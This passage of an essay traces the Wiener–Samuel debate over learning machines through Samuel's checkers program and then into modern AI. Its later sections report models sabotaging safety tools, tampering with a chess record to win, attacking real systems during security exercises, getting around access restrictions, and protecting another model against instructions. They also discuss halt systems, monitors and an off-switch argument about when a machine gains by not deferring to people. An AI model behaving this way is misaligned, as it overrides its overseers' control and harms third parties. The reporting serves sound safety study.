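Wiener's last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), is a short work on cybernetics and religion that grew out of lectures he gave in 1962. In it he cites Samuel's 1959 paper on the checkers program but does not mention the refutation in *Science*. He does address the refutation's main claim. He writes that people may say the designer and programmer built all of the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. He grants that this is "true in one sense", but denies that the programmer must have foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argues, he would have had no difficulty beating the machine, and for a considerable period it beat him.

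The distinction between building something in and foreseeing it is the right answer to Samuel, but Wiener's proof of it is less sound. A man who builds a calculating machine cannot multiply as fast as it does, but he knows in principle what it will do. Samuel might likewise have lost because the computer looked at more moves than he could, even though he fully understood its style of play. Wiener has a better argument a page earlier, where he describes how the machine revises its weights. The weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces might change from 9, 4 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2. The games that produce such a change depend partly on the opponent, so the machine "absorbs part of its playing personality from its opponent". Some of a learning machine's behavior therefore comes from people who did not program it.

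The book's treatment of magic leaves Samuel with less to attack. Wiener retells his stories and says outright that the danger lies in literal-mindedness. This is almost Samuel's own picture of an obedient machine, but Wiener finds that obedience frightening. He says that a goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it to, and that the designer has to foresee every step, whereas a person doing the job could look a little way ahead and then think again.

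He advises keeping people in the feedback loop. He would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. Engineers can also design a device to break down harmlessly, so that a pump, for example, empties itself instead of exploding. He thinks this fail-safe design is legitimate and useful against a danger that engineers already understand, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognized.

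For machine translation, Wiener proposes that an expert human translator act as critic and teacher. The machine could offer many grammatical versions of each sentence, and the translator could choose the one that fits the sense. Mistakes would then be caught before the work is finished, when they are easier to correct. Wiener extends the proposal to medical diagnosis, where he expects that a machine working without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths. He sees no way to extend it to nuclear war, because nobody has fought one with nuclear weapons on both sides, so there are no experts to serve as critics.

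In the book, Wiener also suspected that some people admire machines because a machine lets them avoid blame for a dangerous decision. Armies load some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks for a similar reason, and he expected the official who starts the next atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way. Samuel's doctrine that a machine's intentions are always somebody's is a good corrective, because it means the official cannot plead that the computer decided. But in a large organization, different people may write the program, set its goal and switch it on, so "the programmer" may not identify any one person as responsible.

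Wiener put the matter more bluntly in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published by U.S. News & World Report on 24 February 1964, about three weeks before he died. He called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". If people let themselves become less intelligent than their machines, he said, "that isn't our being assassinated by the machine. That will be suicide." Asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, he answered "If we let them", and added that they would not do so unless people created a setup by which they would, which denies machines an independent will as clearly as anything in Samuel's refutation.

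In the interview, Wiener concedes Samuel's premise but keeps his own conclusion. He repeated his warning about the war game and asked for systems that would show what happens if someone pushes the button under many circumstances, and especially when not to push it. He also thought restraint was possible, since a country that makes a new weapon need not use it immediately. He guessed that people were using computers intelligently in 10 percent of cases, but gave no evidence.

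On the page where the interview begins, Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would think of banning. Samuel could have used the same comparison. It fits a machine whose user knows what it will do, but Wiener was concerned about responsible people whose machine does something they did not foresee.

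### Samuel's last word

Samuel outlived Wiener by 26 years and commented on Wiener's papers for a collected edition. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) discusses Wiener's early paper of the same name, which he dates to 1952 and finds level-headed. He contrasts it with the 1960 article and says that Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He calls these fears "largely unjustified" and considers it an irony of fate that Wiener did not live to see how much the computer would contribute to human progress.

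The passage that Samuel quotes from Wiener's early paper is awkward for his case. Wiener wrote there that the dangers of the machine "are not those of an independent will" and come from our own stupidities and shortcomings, to which it gives material form. He had rejected the idea of a machine will eight years before Samuel set out to refute him. Although Samuel thinks Wiener overestimated the danger from machines, he treats this passage as a sign of complacency, which he attributes partly to Wiener's belief that computers would always be far inferior to the brain in size and complexity. Engineers had since come close to putting a million circuit elements on a chip a centimeter square.

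In 1960 Samuel had argued from logic that a machine could not acquire a will, but in 1981 he argued from experience, which better answered warnings about speed and purpose. That experience was incomplete, however. Samuel notes that the automatic factory, as Wiener imagined it, was "still not fully realized", and governments had not openly given a learning machine the power to launch missiles. Two recent incidents had come closer to what Wiener feared. In November 1979 and June 1980, American warning computers falsely showed Soviet missile attacks, the first time because of a training tape and the second because of a faulty chip. Officers checked the warnings against radar and satellite data and stood the forces down, which they could do because the computers had no authority to launch.

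## Where Wiener and Samuel part, and what the evidence shows

Both men used the checkers program as evidence. Samuel had described it in an IBM journal in July 1959, five months before Wiener's lecture, in enough detail for a reader to check what each man later said about it.

### How the program played and learned

Samuel estimated that a complete analysis of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. A computer that examined three choices every billionth of a second would still need 10²¹ centuries. His program, which ran on an IBM 704, therefore looked only a short way ahead. It normally followed each line of play for three moves, counting each side's moves separately, and went further if a capture or an exchange was possible, up to 20 moves.

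The program scored the position at the end of each line of play, then worked backward, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program. Suppose one move lets the opponent choose between positions worth 9 and 1, and another between positions worth 5 and 4. The program scores the first move 1 and the second 4, so it plays the second. Samuel usually allowed it about 30 seconds a move.

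Samuel tried two ways of making his checkers program learn. In rote learning, the program stored positions it had met, with their scores. When a three-move search ended at a stored position, that position's score already took account of three more moves, so the search in effect reached six moves ahead. Rote learning also needed what Samuel called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, almost every move leads to a position that the program scores as won, so it can keep moving forever without winning. Samuel reduced each score slightly for every move needed to reach the position, and the program then took the shortest route. With about 53,000 stored positions, it opened well, played the middle game poorly, and ranked as "a rather better-than-average novice".

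The other method, which Wiener's argument depends on, adjusted the weights in the scoring function. Samuel fixed the term for the lead in pieces. He supplied 38 other terms, such as control of the center, and the program used 16 of them at a time, replacing those that proved unimportant. It played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights during the game, while Beta kept its own fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a dead end.

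Alpha could revise its weights during a game because looking ahead gives a better estimate than scoring the current board. In an example with invented numbers, advancement (*a*) has a weight of 4, center control (*c*) has a weight of 3, and neither side is ahead in pieces.

| Move | *a* | *c* | Score at 4*a* + 3*c* | Score at 2*a* + 3*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a man forward | 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
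| Occupy the center | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Alpha pushes the man. On its next turn it looks ahead again and scores its position at only 2, so the earlier score was too high by 6. Because advancement produced that score, Alpha lowers the weight on advancement. If this keeps happening and the weight falls from 4 to 2, Alpha will occupy the center instead. The weight can also become negative, as it was after 42 games in Samuel's tests.

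The first tests were erratic. Bad play by the opponent misled the program, and at one stage it compared new scores with scores it had computed using old weights. The weights then swung back and forth. Samuel likened this to the effect of long delays in a feedback loop, a kind of problem that Wiener's cybernetics studies.

### How good the machines of 1960 were

Wiener said that the program could beat its author after 10 to 20 hours, a more cautious figure than Samuel's own 8 or 10. The claim rests on Samuel's word, because the scores he published for the weight-adjusting version come from games it played against itself. It is still easy to believe, because Samuel was no checkers expert and admitted that he had been unable to define some of the experts' concepts. Amateurs who played the machine midway through the first tests called it "tricky but beatable".

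Wiener's remark about clumsy endings is partly right. After 28 games the program still could not win with two kings against one when the single king could move back and forth between two squares in a corner, but it usually won quickly once it was a piece ahead.

People soon claimed much more for the program. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the nation's best players. In a correction reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the later checkers program Chinook, says Nealey did not win the state title until 1966. The game was even until Nealey moved the last man guarding his back row, which gave the program a free king. The program then blundered too, but Nealey missed the chance to draw.

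| Opponent | Program won | Lost | Drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, first 28 games of the first tests | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Itself, first 28 games of the revised tests | 18 | 4 | 6 |
| Nealey, 1962 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nealey, rematch by mail | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Two contenders for the world title, 1966 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Despite these results, the belief that Samuel had solved checkers persisted. In 1992, Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's research council why it had refused to fund his work on the game, and the man first asked whether Samuel hadn't solved it thirty years earlier. Schaeffer's team solved checkers in 2007, showing that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and published the proof in *Science*.

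Wiener was less accurate about chess when he said that machines played "a fair amateur game". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed the record in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). A program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a board of 36 squares. An IBM program had played two games that Newell, Simon and their colleague Shaw called passable for an amateur. Their own program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and they later judged all three programs mediocre. Dreyfus added that in 1965 no program could play even amateur chess. He accused Wiener of spreading a myth by telling a meeting of philosophers that machines could match textbook moves into the middle game.

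The mathematician Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that Dreyfus had left out Wiener's next sentence, which said that when the machines go wrong they "commit absurdities". Papert had also arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. The loss fairly counted against Dreyfus's view that chess programs had stagnated, but it is not evidence about the programs of 1960, on which he was closer to the truth. Papert also pointed out that Wiener was contrasting weak chess programs with checkers programs that, he said, played better than a master until the end game. The eight losses in 1966 show that this claim about checkers was also wrong.

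In his article, Wiener reported that some friends expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make his own prediction because he was no chess expert. Belle, a machine built at Bell Laboratories, earned the title of United States master in 1983, just inside that range. The friends' forecast was more accurate than Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer to beat the champion in a match.

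Wiener's main example was sound, although he exaggerated what related machines could do. His errors don't affect the argument with Samuel, which depends on a program learning to outplay its author, not on how well it plays against masters.

### Whether a learned move is the programmer's intention

Samuel gave his program the rules of checkers, a list of features, a procedure for adjusting their weights, and the aim of getting ahead in pieces. He did not give it the correct weights, whose signs and sizes he called "unknown and unspecified". After 13 or 14 games of the revised tests, the program had reversed many of its initial signs, which were wrong. By the 42nd game, after 1,039 sets of adjustments, its largest adjustable weight was on a term that combined mobility with control of the center.

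Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions explains why he is responsible for the resulting moves. But Samuel could not have said beforehand what they would be, which is all Wiener's argument required.

Foreseeing the results of a rule one has written has since become harder. Each of Samuel's features had a name and a definition, but nobody assigned a meaning to any of the billions of weights in a large language model, a program trained to continue and respond to text. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* summarizes an experiment published in November 2025 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Researchers trained a model on real programming tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. The model began to hide its aims, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

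Samuel could answer that people wrote the training procedure. They also deliberately taught the model about ways to cheat and chose tasks that rewarded cheating, so they had put the cheating in. The sabotage is harder to trace to them. The same procedure produced it, but they had to test the finished model to discover it.

### Whether people can step in

The checkers program supports Samuel on this point. Nothing irreversible happens in a game of checkers, the program regularly printed its leading weights, and Samuel could restore an earlier set by hand.

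Samuel could not follow the program's reasoning as it played. It took 7.5 milliseconds to evaluate one position with 16 terms, so it could evaluate up to 4,000 positions in 30 seconds. A person checking one position a minute would need up to 67 hours to check a single move. Samuel didn't have to do this because he could wait and see who won, which is a good way to supervise a machine when a bad result does no harm.

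The companies that train the largest models now treat stopping them as an engineering problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, about as long as Samuel's machine took over one move. A model that ran one command a second could run up to 35 more before it stopped. Wiener's condition for effective control depends on the total time people need to receive information, understand it and act. The 35 seconds covers only acting, because it starts when somebody gives the order.

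OpenAI shortens the rest by cutting training off from the internet and automatically stopping a job if a monitor detects that the model has reached it anyway, so nobody has to understand the problem in a hurry. But people must decide in advance what the monitor should detect, and as Wiener said of fail-safe design, this works only against dangers that people have already recognized.

Getting the information can take far longer than acting on it. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that models had reached the open internet during security exercises and attacked real systems. To find the cases, it had to search 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person reading one a minute without stopping would need about 900 years, so only another program could do the search. The models had left a full record of their actions, as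 Samuel's program did on its printer, but people were not reading it at the time.

Samuel could correctly say that a human mistake caused these incidents, since somebody had misconfigured the exercises and the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But Wiener's argument does not depend on the machine being at fault. He asked whether people would find out soon enough, and in these cases they found out after the attacks.

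### Whether a wrong purpose needs a will

The best evidence for Wiener's view of purpose is in Samuel's own paper. The programmer had to tell the machine that losing pieces is bad. If he reversed the sign of that term, Samuel wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to get rid of his pieces, and learning would only make it more skillful at losing them. The machine in this example has no will and its learning works correctly, yet every improvement makes the result worse for anyone who wanted to win at ordinary checkers. Wiener's war machine presents the same problem, and Samuel had published his example ten months before Wiener's article.

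A footnote gives a further example from the learning procedure, which adjusted the program's scoring so that the score of the present position would agree with the score after looking ahead. Samuel saw that the program could get perfect agreement from a score unrelated to good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so the two scores would always agree and the program would have nothing left to learn. He prevented this by requiring the score to include the lead in pieces. He could do so because he had spotted the loophole and because checkers has a simple measure of who is ahead.

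Researchers now call this specification gaming, which means succeeding by the stated measure without producing the result people wanted. In February 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues told several language models to win at chess against a much stronger program. Some of the models tampered with the record of the game instead of outplaying their opponent. People normally assume that an instruction to win means winning by legal moves.

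In the attacks during Anthropic's security exercises, models again did harm by carrying out an assignment. Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved badly but had kept trying to solve the exercises they were given, though in some cases they tried to stop the task. Researchers then edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. This weakens the defense that the machine had merely been misinformed.

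Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases from October. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in other cases got around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact, so these cases show how machines go wrong while pursuing a task but do not support predictions of catastrophe. Samuel, who in 1981 still thought Wiener's fears largely unjustified, could fairly have cited the minimal impact.

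Other findings don't fit the picture of a literal-minded servant so well. Anthropic has also described tests in which a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", for example by protecting another model. Samuel denied that a machine could ever do this. He might reply that "motivation" is only a name for a pattern of behavior, and that a model trained on human writing picks up human patterns. But then the motive would come partly from millions of writers who never gave the machine an instruction, and not only from its programmers. Wiener's argument doesn't depend on these cases, but they matter because Samuel had offered the machine's lack of a will as a reason for reassurance.

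### What later researchers did with Wiener's sentence

Wiener's warning about the purpose we put into a machine found a new audience among people who study the risks of artificial intelligence. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a post that came out of a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice with the institute's concerns. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has developed the warning furthest. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he quotes it as a criticism of his whole field, which had long built machines by giving them a fixed objective and making them better at achieving it. He thinks people will never be able to state their purposes completely, so he proposes machines that are uncertain what people want and look for evidence of it in what people do.

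Russell and his colleagues Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Abbeel worked out what this means for an off switch. Let *U* be the value to a person of an action the machine could take. The machine can act, which is worth the average of *U*, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the person decide. A person who knows *U* will permit the action when *U* is positive and stop it otherwise, so waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the value of either alternative.

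Suppose an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for a person to decide has an expected value of 6, because the person prevents the loss. The expected value is therefore higher if the machine leaves its off switch working. This is not true of a bottle-making machine that has no uncertainty about its aim, since every stoppage only reduces its output.

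This depends on the person knowing the answer. If the person decides wrongly in a fraction *e* of cases, waiting is worth

6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which drops below 2 once *e* is more than 0.4. A machine that people understand too slowly will often get a guess from them instead of a judgment, and if the guesses are bad enough, even Russell's uncertain machine does better by its own reckoning to go ahead without asking.
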